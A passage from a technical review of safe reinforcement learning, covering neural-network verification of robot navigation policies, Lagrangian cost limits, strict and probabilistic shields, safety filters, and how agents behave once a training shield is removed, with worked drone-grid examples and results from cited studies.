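- If t is above 0.8, the total is 2(t − 0.8) − 0.3, which is positive when t exceeds 0.95.

The solver could therefore return d = 0.03 and t = 0.97, an input for which the robot drives into the obstacle because the target is far away. No number of trials with targets at 0.9 or closer would reveal this failure. If the weight on the second ReLU were 1 instead of 2, the total could not rise above −0.1, and the solver would prove the property for infinitely many inputs at once.

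Each ReLU in a policy network is either active or inactive, so a policy with 32 ReLUs has up to 2³², or about 4 billion, combinations. Solvers can rule out large groups of them together, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

An input that breaks the property shows how the policy would act on that input, but the policy may never receive it. The solver can usually set each sensor reading independently within its permitted range, so it may return a combination that no real room could produce. Even if the situation is physically possible, the policy may never steer the robot into it.

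A proof can also miss unsafe behaviour, because it covers only the properties researchers specify. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli note that earlier work typically used three to five broad properties, which leave out some unsafe situations. Moving obstacles and robots with many joints make a complete list of properties impractical.

### Agents with clean records and unsafe inputs

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compared trials and verification on the same agents. They trained more than 250 agents on each of two navigation tasks, using PPO for 500 episodes and changing only the random seed. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent crosses a small arena using four distance sensors. It gains 5 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for a collision, and either ends the episode.

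The team analysed the five best agents more closely. In Particle World, these agents reached the target in 91% to 97% of attempts, about 95% on average, and had no collisions in 100 random trials. For each of the five, the solver still found inputs that led the agent to violate the safety properties. The researchers also report that none of the hundreds of trained agents they analysed was safe for every input.

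Most of the inputs the solver considered could never occur, which weakens this result. The network receives eight numbers: the four distances, the agent's position and the target's position. In each of the task's five maps, the agent's position largely determines the four distances. But the solver searched for violations across every combination of the eight numbers, including distances that are impossible at the agent's position.

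But the same five agents did collide in a separate measurement without a shield, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are shares of episodes, each agent had a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, and the chance that all five would do so was about 16%, so their collision-free trials were moderately lucky. On the same assumption, each agent would collide between 2,100 and 6,200 times in a million episodes.

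Some of those collisions may have a cause other than the inputs the solver found. The solver assumed that the agent always takes its top-rated action, but at least some of the team's runs involved random choices.

Another measurement suggests that some unsafe inputs lie in parts of the input space that agents visit often. Corsi and colleagues divided the input space of each Particle World agent into regions where they had proved the agent safe and regions where they had not. The agents spent 29% to 45% of their steps in the unproved regions. These figures overstate the danger, because a region counts as unproved if it contains a single unsafe input, and the team also merged some safe regions into unsafe ones to save time.

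Reachability is less of a problem in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022), where the policies control a small wheeled robot with no map. The robot receives seven laser distance readings plus the direction and distance of the target, and it can go forward, turn left or turn right. Obstacles could stand almost anywhere around the robot, so many more combinations of readings are physically possible.

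The team trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms and kept only policies that succeeded in at least 96% of attempts during training. They then checked three collision properties, for obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. A policy broke a property only if it drove into the obstacle when it could have turned towards a clear direction.

| Algorithm | Policies checked | Policies that broke at least one collision property |
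|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 |
| REINFORCE | 260 | 256 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 |
| Total | 780 | 752 |

Three further properties covered endless turning on the spot, which is a task failure rather than a safety violation. Only two of the 780 policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks.

The researchers confirmed on a physical robot that policies flagged by the solver were flawed, but they do not report how often these flaws would appear on ordinary trips. A policy that succeeds 96% of the time avoids most obstacles, so the count of 752 policies with a weakness somewhere does not measure how often they crash.

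Amir and colleagues also tried a faster search, a gradient attack, which starts from an ordinary input and changes it step by step to raise the wrong action's score. It found 1,421 of the collision violations, while the solver found 2,126. A gradient attack also cannot prove that a policy is safe, because a bad input may exist even if the attack doesn't find one.

The team saved each agent at five points in training and checked whether it kept what it had learned. With DDQN, they counted 21 cases in which a policy that had been free of endless circling was no longer free of it after more training. There were 10 such cases with REINFORCE and one with PPO. Success rates stayed high throughout, so this kind of forgetting would be easy to miss.

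### Failures that the score does not show

Some unsafe behaviour happens all the time but goes unnoticed because researchers measure only the score. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 Atari games and checked them on seven trained agents. The agents came from five algorithms: DQN, three of its successors (Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow) and A3C.

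Learning was off, and the agents made no random choices. The only variation was a short random wait at the start, which gave 30 possible openings per game. The researchers played each opening to the end, so every violation they found occurred in actual play. An agent satisfied a property only if it never violated it in any of the 30 runs.

Every agent violated the same 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 properties held for all the agents. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed.

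These counts depend on a broad definition of "unsafe". One property for Bowling treats every throw that isn't a strike as a violation, and many others forbid losing a life. A good human player would violate some of these too. Violations of the easy properties are more revealing. In Assault, every agent let the gun overheat, which loses a life, although the player can prevent this by not firing for a moment.

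The paper's conclusion describes the remaining violations as relatively rare, but its results do not support this. For most combinations, an agent either satisfied the property in all 30 games or violated it in all 30. Checking a single game for violations would have revealed many of these failures.

A shield that looked three steps ahead prevented all the violations that the researchers classed as simple, including the overheating gun. Before each action, it ran the game emulator forward and blocked any action that left no safe way to continue. It could not prevent violations caused by much earlier mistakes. In Bowling, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw. Even with a five-step shield, the DQN agent still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every game, and the IQN agent violated 21.

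The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average. This may explain why training had not removed the violations, since an agent that learns from its score has little reason to avoid mistakes that barely lower that score.

The score can also stay high while behaviour becomes less safe. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, tracked a wheeled robot throughout training in simulation. One safety property required the robot to turn right if obstacles were close on the left and in front, and another was the mirror image. For each property, they estimated the safe rate, which is the share of inputs covered by the property for which the policy obeys it.

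The safe rate was high at the start, when the robot hardly moved. It later rose along with the success rate as the robot learned the task. Around epoch 25,000, after a long run of successful epochs, the safe rate fell. The robot was learning shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles, and its reward may well have favoured this trade-off. A similar pattern appeared with a robot arm but not in a pole-balancing task.

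A designer who watched only the success rate would probably have kept training and ended up with a less safe policy. The safe rate gives every input equal weight, however often the robot encounters it, so it does not measure how often the robot would crash. The method also estimates the network's outputs from samples, so it can miss unsafe inputs and does not provide a proof.

### What researchers can prove in 2026

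The policies in these studies are tiny. Each of the 780 robot policies has two hidden layers of 16 units and 483 parameters. The solver usually checked for a single collision within seconds. Checks for 12 consecutive turns usually took hours, and many reached the 12-hour limit.

Solvers can handle far larger networks if the question is narrower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The solver must check whether changing pixels in a given image can alter its label, and in the easiest cases only one pixel may change. Restricting the input this tightly leaves many ReLUs with only one possible case. A property such as "whatever the target's position, never go forward here" covers a much wider range of inputs. The competition also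 includes vision transformers, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify.

According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), the mature verification tools check one decision at a time. The survey's comparison tests whether sensor noise can change the action a fully connected ReLU network chooses in small tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft and avoiding aircraft collisions.

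Some methods map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. For one aircraft network, computing an exact map took an hour and 46 minutes. Approximate methods covered about 90% of the unsafe inputs in 13 seconds or less.

To prove that an agent never reaches an unsafe state, researchers also need a model of the environment. They start from a set of possible states, calculate every state the agent could be in after one step, and repeat. Because exact calculation is rarely feasible, they use a slightly larger set that is easier to describe. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the agent is safe within the model. If it does contain some, the agent may still be safe, because it may be unable to reach them. The number of unreachable states included this way tends to grow with every step, which makes it difficult to prove safety over many steps.

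In a car-steering example from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), a trained controller had no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.3%. The safety proof still failed, with a possible violation after three steps. The simulated runs almost never visited several of the regions involved, so the researchers could not tell whether the danger was real but rare or came from the proof's approximation.

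They repaired the controller anyway. It divides the input space into small cells and assigns one action to each, so they could change the action in 39 cells without changing the rest. The repair took 42 seconds, and the new controller passed the proof.

The same method worked on five controllers trained to keep a car from hitting the one in front. After the repair, the researchers proved that all five would never cause a collision when started from about 96% of the relevant states in which braking could still prevent a crash. Average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The team also gave conventional neural networks 200,000 extra training steps with a method meant to improve safety, but none became completely safe in tests.

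A policy can therefore be provably safe without a shield, but this proof depended on corrections made after training. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few state variables and say that larger systems are the main challenge.

Policies with memory remain especially hard to verify. The solver has to consider both the agent's possible memories and its current observation, and it may return a combination that no sequence of events could produce. The 2026 survey lists this as an open problem, along with transformers and rare failures that develop over many steps.

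## Cost limits and shields: what each one guarantees

When designers cannot prove that a trained policy is safe, they can train it under a cost limit, which restricts only the average harm, or add a shield. A strict shield keeps the agent out of unsafe states in every episode, but only if the shield's model of the environment is right.

### How training finds the price of harm

Let R(π) be the expected return of a policy π and C(π) its expected cost. The constrained problem is to

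maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. Lagrangian methods turn this into ordinary reinforcement learning by charging the agent a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost. The agent then maximises

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the cost limit and falls while the agent stays below it. Designers therefore choose the limit, and training adjusts the penalty, which they would otherwise have to guess.

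On the windy grid, the drone's short route was worth 0.69 and led to a crash on 5% of flights, while its long route was worth 0.57 and never led to one. With a penalty of 2.4 per crash, the two routes are equally good, because 0.69 − 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.57. The drone flies the short route if the penalty is lower than that and the long route if it is higher.

With a limit of 0.03 crashes per flight and a step size of 1, the penalty per crash rises by 0.02 after each round of short flights and falls by 0.03 after each round of long ones. If the drone always immediately learns the best route for the new penalty, the penalty ends up cycling around 2.4, with three short rounds for every two long ones, and the average crash rate is exactly 0.03.

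At any moment, though, the drone's policy either exceeds the cost limit or earns less reward than the limit allows. If designers freeze the policy when training ends, it will have one of these two problems, depending on when they stop.

### Problems that no fixed penalty can solve

This cycling can also occur in problems other than the drone's. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some constrained problems, no fixed weighting of reward and cost leads the agent to the right policy.

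Their example has a base and two regions to monitor. From the base, the agent must go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One solution is to choose between the two available moves at random every time, which splits the agent's time equally between the three places.

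To replace the requirements with a weighted reward, designers could pay 1 point per step at the base, w₁ in the first region and w₂ in the second:

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. That leaves too little time for the regions.
- If either weight is above 1, the best policy settles permanently in the region that pays most.
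- If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the right one.

Adjusting the weights during training helps only in a limited sense. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that its reward comes close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements by some margin and that the adjustments never stop. It does not show that the policy itself approaches a solution.

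They therefore give the policy the current weights as an extra input and keep updating them after training. A weight grows while the agent falls behind on a requirement, so it acts as a memory. In a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every requirement. A more common method improves the policy gradually while the weights change. When it was used on the simpler problem, one weight passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy switched only about 8,000 rounds later.

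With this remedy, the windy-grid drone would still crash on 3% of flights, as its limit allows. The memory can also be used for a stricter goal, keeping every run within its cost budget. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method with this goal, by Sootla and colleagues, that tracks how much of the budget the agent has left and sets the reward to minus infinity once it runs out. The 2026 paper gives up this goal and uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove how fast the agent learns and by how much it exceeds the budget.

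### What an average cost of 25 allows

Suppose every violation costs at least 1. The share of episodes with a violation then cannot exceed the average cost per episode, so a limit of 0.01 on that average would keep the share at or below 1%. A limit of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the share, because every episode could contain a violation without the average exceeding the limit.

The usual cost limit in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, is 25. *SGPC* (2026) uses it for eight of the tasks, also tests limits of 15 and 5, and runs 500 episodes per method after training. Even a limit of 5 is far too high to bound the share of unsafe episodes.

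Discounting weakens a cost limit just as it weakens a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, a limit of 0.03 on the discounted cost would allow the agent to crash 50 steps into 39% of trips.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a much faster successor to Safety-Gymnasium. Its eight tasks come in three levels of difficulty. A trained policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25, the same threshold as in Safety-Gymnasium. In the speed tasks, each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, so an agent can speed for 24 steps in every episode and still count as safe.

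Many agents fail even this lenient test. Standard PPO, which ignores costs, was safe in two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest. When Tomilin and colleagues subtracted the costs from its reward, the numbers rose to seven, three and two. A version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier did best overall, though no method was best on every task. They also found that learning safe policies from camera images remains largely unsolved.

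Very few benchmarks report how many episodes contain no violation. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports this number for 11 methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the cost limit set to zero for the ten existing methods. The table shows some of the results for Point Goal, in which a robot has to reach a target among many hazards.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Average cost | Average reward |
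|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 15% | 110 | 7.2 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 47% | 42 | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 18 | 2.4 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 79% | 17 | 0.11 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 86% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | 8.7 | −2.5 |

The last four methods would all count as safe under the usual limit of 25 on average cost per episode, yet between 12% and 32% of their episodes contained a violation. Those episodes had higher costs than the overall average. Under constrained policy optimisation, for example, the average cost was 9.3, but all of it came from 14% of episodes, which had an average cost of about 66.

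These numbers come from the last 50 episodes of training, while the agents were still learning and choosing their actions partly at random. They might have done better with their policies frozen. Results were much better on easier tasks. In a hopping task with a speed limit, constrained policy optimisation had no violations and earned one of the higher rewards.

A limit of zero causes problems for the training methods. Measured cost is never negative, so the Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. If it starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it becomes too high, the agent stays too cautious to do its task. Whenever no nearby policy meets the limit, constrained policy optimisation ignores the reward and tries only to reduce cost, which helps to explain its negative rewards.

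SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction (75% in the main experiments) of the largest cost reduction it could make, and improves the reward as far as that requirement allows. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost in any environment with finitely many states. The practical version relies on noisy estimates, and violations still occurred in almost a third of episodes on Point Goal. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining it with safeguards during use.

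They also raised the cost limit for the existing methods to 15. On the easier tasks, the agents used up the extra allowance and became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but the agents were clearly less safe.

### Computing a shield by hand

A strict shield doesn't depend on averages. Könighofer and colleagues describe computing the shield as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move. This computation can be done by hand on a small grid.

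A drone can fly one cell north or east on each move, but wind may push it north-east instead. Cells 4B and 4C contain buildings, and the flight ends safely when the drone reaches row D or column 5.

The computation begins by marking the two buildings as unsafe. It then marks every cell from which the wind can bring the drone into a marked cell whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until no new cells qualify:

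1. In the first round, 3A and 3B qualify. From 3B, both moves can end in the building at 4C, and from 3A both can end in 4B.
2. In the second round, 2A qualifies, because either move can end in 3B.
3. In the third round, no cell qualifies. From 1A, for example, flying north leads to 1B or 2B, and neither has a mark.

The unmarked cells form the safe region. In each one, the shield allows only moves that keep the agent in the region, whatever the wind does.

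| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | end | end | end | end | end |
| **C** | north or east | north or east | north only | building | end |
| **B** | north or east | north only | dangerous | building | end |
| **A** | north only | dangerous | dangerous | east only | end |

A cell is dangerous if the wind can force a crash from it, regardless of how close it is to a building. Cell 2A is two columns away from the nearest building, but the wind can force a crash from there within two moves. The drone can always leave cell 4A safely by flying east, even though that cell touches a building.

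The shield guarantees that a drone starting in the safe region never hits a building, provided the model includes everything the wind can do. The proof is by induction. Every unmarked cell has at least one move that cannot lead to a marked cell, since otherwise the computation would have marked it. The shield allows only such moves. A drone in the safe region therefore always has an allowed move, and every allowed move keeps it in the region, which contains no buildings.

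This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds for an agent that has just started training, one that has forgotten how to avoid the danger, and one that picks its actions at random.

The shield also blocks no more than it has to. Once the drone enters a dangerous cell, the wind can cause a crash whatever the drone does, so any shield with the same guarantee must keep the drone out of every such cell.

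A shield that guarantees safety in this sense does not guarantee that the agent will complete its task. On a grid where drones can hover, a drone that never moves would satisfy the shield forever. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can at least keep an agent out of states from which it can no longer succeed, such as having too little battery left to reach the destination.

### Shields that accept some risk

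The strict shield treats a gust that happens once in a million flights like one that happens every day. Where some risk is unavoidable or acceptable, designers can use a probabilistic shield. It calculates the risk of taking action a in state s over the next h steps:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest risk that any choice of later actions can achieve from s′. The value of m is 1 in unsafe states and, when no steps remain, 0 in all other states. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε.

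If the wind diverts 5% of the drone's moves, flying north from 3B has a risk of 5%. Flying north from 2A is dangerous only if the wind pushes the drone to 3B and then diverts it again, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A shield with a 1% threshold lets the drone enter 2A and fly north from there, although the strict shield would keep it out of 2A.

The drone may still end up in 3B, where the risk of every move exceeds the threshold. The software of Pranger and Könighofer then allows only the least risky action. The shields in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also allow actions whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest.

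Designers usually limit h to something like the length of a mission. Without a limit, even a tiny risk at every step adds up to a near certainty, so the shield would block almost as much as a strict one.

### How small risks add up to 34%

The risk formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step. Könighofer and colleagues use a four-step example to show what happens when it doesn't. At each step, action A is completely safe, while action B leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. The designers want the total risk over the four steps to be at most 0.1.

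At the first step, B has a risk of exactly 0.1 if the agent takes A from then on, so the shield allows it. If the agent survives, the same calculation gives the same answer at the second step, and again at the third and fourth. An agent that takes B every time ends in an unsafe state with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

That is more than three times the limit, even though the shield allowed every action. On a chain of 20 steps, the risk would be 88%. Lowering the threshold slightly, to 0.09, would make the shield block B everywhere, even for an agent that would have taken B only once and stayed within the limit.

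Könighofer and colleagues also consider a shield that records whether the agent has already taken B. They prefer the version without memory because shields that track past risks tend to be overcautious and hard to compute. The threshold of the memoryless shield therefore applies to the risk of each decision, not of a whole run.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

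The proof uses only a few states. The agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can choose a harmless action or one that certainly leads to an unsafe state. The limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms has a risk of 50% and is acceptable, while a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 100% and exceeds the limit.

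A cost limit covers everything that could happen under a policy, but a shield observes only what the agent does. If the agent chooses the harmful action in the first room, the shield's observations don't show what the agent would have done in the second. Blocking the action interferes with an acceptable policy, but allowing it in both rooms lets the unacceptable policy through.

Heck and colleagues therefore accept shields that are always safe but sometimes block more than necessary. They begin with the strict shield and add permissions one at a time, each for a particular choice after a particular history. After each addition, they compute the highest risk any permitted policy could reach and withdraw the permission if that risk exceeds the limit. On the four-step chain, such a shield could permit B at the first step but would then have to refuse it at every later step of the same run.

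The shield can become more permissive between episodes while the agent is in use. The researchers prove that updating it after every step, instead of after every episode, can allow unsafe policies.

The tests of the method used small models, a risk limit of 20%, and agents that pursued the reward and ignored safety. The "simple shield" in the table evaluates each step separately.

| Task | Risk without a shield | Risk with a simple shield | Risk with the new shield | Choices allowed by a strict shield | Choices allowed by the new shield |
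|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2% | 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 47.9% | 9.7% | 77% | 91% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% | 21% | 66% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 16% | 74% |

In two of the four tasks, the simple shield allowed every action and the agent exceeded the cost limit. The agent never exceeded the limit with the new shield, which also allowed far more of the agent's actions than a strict shield did in three of the four tasks.

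Heck and colleagues also trained agents on rewards that favoured safe choices. Without a shield, these agents' risk was between 1.4% and 6.3% in three of the tasks. In the corridor it was 12.5%, the same as for the agent that ignored safety. The team calculated these risks from the model, with the policies fixed.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead gives the agent a risk budget. Before each step, the agent assigns a budget to every state it might reach next. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the agent's current budget, and an unsafe state always gets a budget of 1.

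On the four-step chain, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the 10% chance of an unsafe state uses up 0.1 × 1, the whole budget. If it avoids the unsafe state, it has no budget left and must take A from then on. If it takes A first, it keeps its 0.1 for later. Either way, it can take B only once, so the total risk stays at 10%.

The paper proves that this shield admits all safe policies and no unsafe ones. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the agent now gives the shield more information. In the example with two rooms, the agent has to declare in advance how it divides its budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

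### The model may be wrong

Each of these guarantees applies only to the shield's model. If the map of the windy grid omitted a building, or the wind could push the drone two cells instead of one, the drone could crash even with a correct proof. Könighofer and colleagues list this dependence on the model first among the considerations for using shields.

Two recent methods deal with unknown probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses recorded or simulated steps to estimate a range for each probability, then computes a shield for the worst values in those ranges. The designers choose the confidence level with which the ranges contain the true values. If the ranges do contain them, the agent stays within its risk limit in training and in use. With more data, the ranges narrow and the shield blocks fewer actions. In the paper's experiments, agents whose shields used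 a single best estimate of each probability could exceed the limit.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* collects the data during training, which creates a trade-off between safety and gathering data. Suppose the data so far suggest that an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses 30% and blocks the action. The agent then never tries it, so the range never narrows, even if the true probability is 10%. An optimistic shield uses 10% and allows the action, which provides the missing data but may exceed the limit.

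The amount of data involved can be large. One of the paper's estimators uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which estimating a single probability to within w with 95% confidence takes about

ln(40) / (2w²)

observations. That is about 185 for an accuracy of 10 percentage points and about 18,400 for one percentage point. A shield that needs all its ranges to be right at once requires more for each of them.

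The adaptive method also assumes that the designers know every possible outcome of every action and lack only the probabilities. If the model leaves out a building, collecting more data about the wind would not correct the omission.

Reusing data can weaken a guarantee too. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate a safe region directly from observed steps, including in environments with continuous states. Their basic guarantee applies to a region chosen in advance and checked on independent data. If the system uses the same data to search for the region and keep updating it, they call the result a practical template, which has no guarantee unless someone certifies it separately.

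### The shield may misread the state

A shield can prevent the drone from entering any cell that the model labels as a building, but only if it receives the drone's correct position. It cannot correct the error when a camera fails to recognise a building. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the shield's model. If this function returns 1B when the drone is in 2A, the shield allows the move east that it should block.

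The shields based on belief supports described earlier can cope with missing information, but they too rely on the observations being correct.

### Large systems are hard to compute

The marking procedure's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the model can become enormous. Two drones on a 100-by-100 grid have 100 million combinations of positions, and a third drone raises this to a trillion.

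Designers can often shrink the model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that existing methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

Someone also has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer regard as the main remaining obstacle now that their software connects shields to common reinforcement learning tools. The software can generate models automatically for their own family of grid worlds, but users must write models of other environments by hand in a specialised language.

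### Does blocking hold back learning?

A shield can slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent may learn its task better after visiting some unsafe states, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. A shield that replaces actions can also lead the agent to credit the reward to the wrong action, so they recommend crediting it to the action the shield carried out.

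These problems arise during learning. In the long run, a good enough shield need not reduce performance at all. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved this for safety filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. A safety filter does the same job as a shield but works directly on the original environment, which often has continuous states. The result requires a perfect filter, which leaves an action unchanged if that action is certain to keep the agent in the safe region and otherwise replaces it with one that is.

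The agent experiences the environment and the filter together as one ordinary environment in which every action is safe, so the usual learning algorithms still converge. No policy can score higher there than the best safe policy, because the filter turns every action into a safe one. The agent can also follow the best safe policy, because the filter never changes that policy's actions. The highest achievable return is therefore the best safe policy's return. An agent that comes within a given distance of that return in training will be equally close to it when it runs with the filter.

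The theorem uses the best policy that takes no risk as its comparison. The filter would still keep the windy-grid drone from taking the short route, reducing its return from 0.69 to 0.57. The theorem also does not cover how fast the agent learns, and it assumes that the agent starts in the safe region and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. An adaptive shield violates the last assumption while it is changing.

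Perfect filters are rarely available. Oh and colleagues note that exact computation does not scale beyond about six continuous dimensions, while their test tasks in Safety-Gymnasium have more than 40. They used two approximations with a simulated car:

- **A learned filter** trains a neural network to judge whether the car can still avoid failure, and overrides the action when the network's answer is no.
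- **A rollout filter** simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre. It lets the action through only if the car comes to a stop without a violation, since a stationary car is known to be safe.

In one task, the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in either task in any of five training runs. With the learned filter, it had some violations, though fewer than the agents without a filter. A learned filter can be wrong, as the classifier in Road Runner was, and its errors void the guarantee.

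Both kinds of filtered agent earned at least as much reward as the two unfiltered ones, which used constrained policy optimisation and SAC. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster than the others and earned clearly more reward. Accidents are likely in that task because the agent moves at high speed close to a wall, and the filter kept it from wasting training on them.

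The SAC agent's only incentive to be safe was that a violation ended the episode, so it lost all later reward. It had many violations early on, but the running total levelled off as training continued. The agent was evidently learning to be safer in these two tasks, where staying inside the walls and away from the pillars also earned more reward. The rollout filter prevented violations from the first step.

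## What the agent has learned when the shield is removed

Designers cannot always keep a shield in place, because it may be too restrictive for the task or too slow to compute. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) timed a safety filter for a team of 20 robots. The filter took 16.9 milliseconds per decision, about a third of the time available, and required every robot's state and intended move. Training the agents with the filter and then removing it would be convenient.

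The experiments suggest that training behind a shield alone rarely teaches an agent to avoid unsafe states once the shield is removed. The agent usually comes to rely on the shield, unless something in training also teaches it that the blocked actions are bad.

### Why blocking an action does not teach the agent to avoid it

An agent learns from the results of its actions, but it never sees the result of an action the shield blocks. If the shield prevents every crash, the agent learns nothing from a crash penalty, however large.

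Suppose a drone can move in four directions and the shield blocks two of them. The policy gives each move a score, and the probability of a move is proportional to e^score. All four scores start at 0. Training behind the shield changes only the scores of the two allowed moves, raising the better move's score to 2 and lowering the other's to −2. With the shield on, the drone takes the better move 98% of the time and looks almost perfectly trained.

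The blocked moves still have a score of 0. Without the shield, each of them has a probability of

1 / (e² + e⁻² + 1 + 1) ≈ 10.5%

The drone would therefore make an unsafe move about 21% of the time in this cell. If a neural network produces the scores, training on other states would also change the scores of the blocked moves, possibly raising them.

A shielded agent also gets little practice near unsafe states, because the shield keeps it away from them. Once the shield is removed, one bad move may put the agent in a situation it has never encountered.

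One remedy is to penalise the agent each time the shield blocks an action. The shielded Pong agent received this penalty during training and rarely attempted a violation once it had mastered the game.

### Removing the shield suddenly or gradually

Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE agents on their six tasks with a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. They then either switched it off or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The agents kept learning in both cases.

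Agents whose shield was suddenly switched off committed an average of 1,867 violations during learning and 502 afterwards. The violations during learning all came after the first 1,000 episodes, in which the shield allowed none. If training lasted 5,000 episodes, about 47% of the remaining 4,000 contained a violation. Carr and colleagues explain that these agents relied too heavily on the shield. They remembered some good decisions but still had to learn which actions were unsafe.

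Practicing with a shield did help, since 502 is about half the count for agents that never had one. Those agents often struggled to find any reward, while the shielded agents had already succeeded.

When the shield was removed gradually, there were an average of 27 violations during learning and 5 afterwards. If the second count also covers 5,000 episodes, the violation rate after learning was 0.1%, compared with 10% after the shield was switched off suddenly.

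Removing the shield gradually lets the agent learn the consequences of unsafe actions a few at a time. Suppose the shield blocks each unsafe action with probability p = 0.95, and the agent attempts five in an episode. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The agent may then hit a trap and lose 1,000 points, but most of its episodes still go well. It can learn to avoid that action while the rest of its behaviour continues to earn reward.

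When bad experiences happen evidently matters more than how many there are. The agents that lost their shield suddenly had about 70 times as many violations to learn from, yet they ended up less safe, probably because so many episodes failed at once that the agents also lost some of their good behaviour.

The shield was still blocking many actions during gradual removal, which partly explains the low violation count. The 5 violations after learning are better evidence about the policy, if p had reached zero by then.

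Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents "remain safe" after initial training with a shield. That claim is too strong, and they acknowledge later in the paper that gradual removal cannot prevent violations completely. An average of 5 violations over six tasks makes 30. If all 30 came from one task with 5,000 episodes, its violation rate would be 0.6%. That rate would not be acceptable for a car, but it may be acceptable where the shield was overcautious and an unsafe state is merely unfortunate, which is one use the researchers have in mind.

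### Snake agents that learned more from crashing

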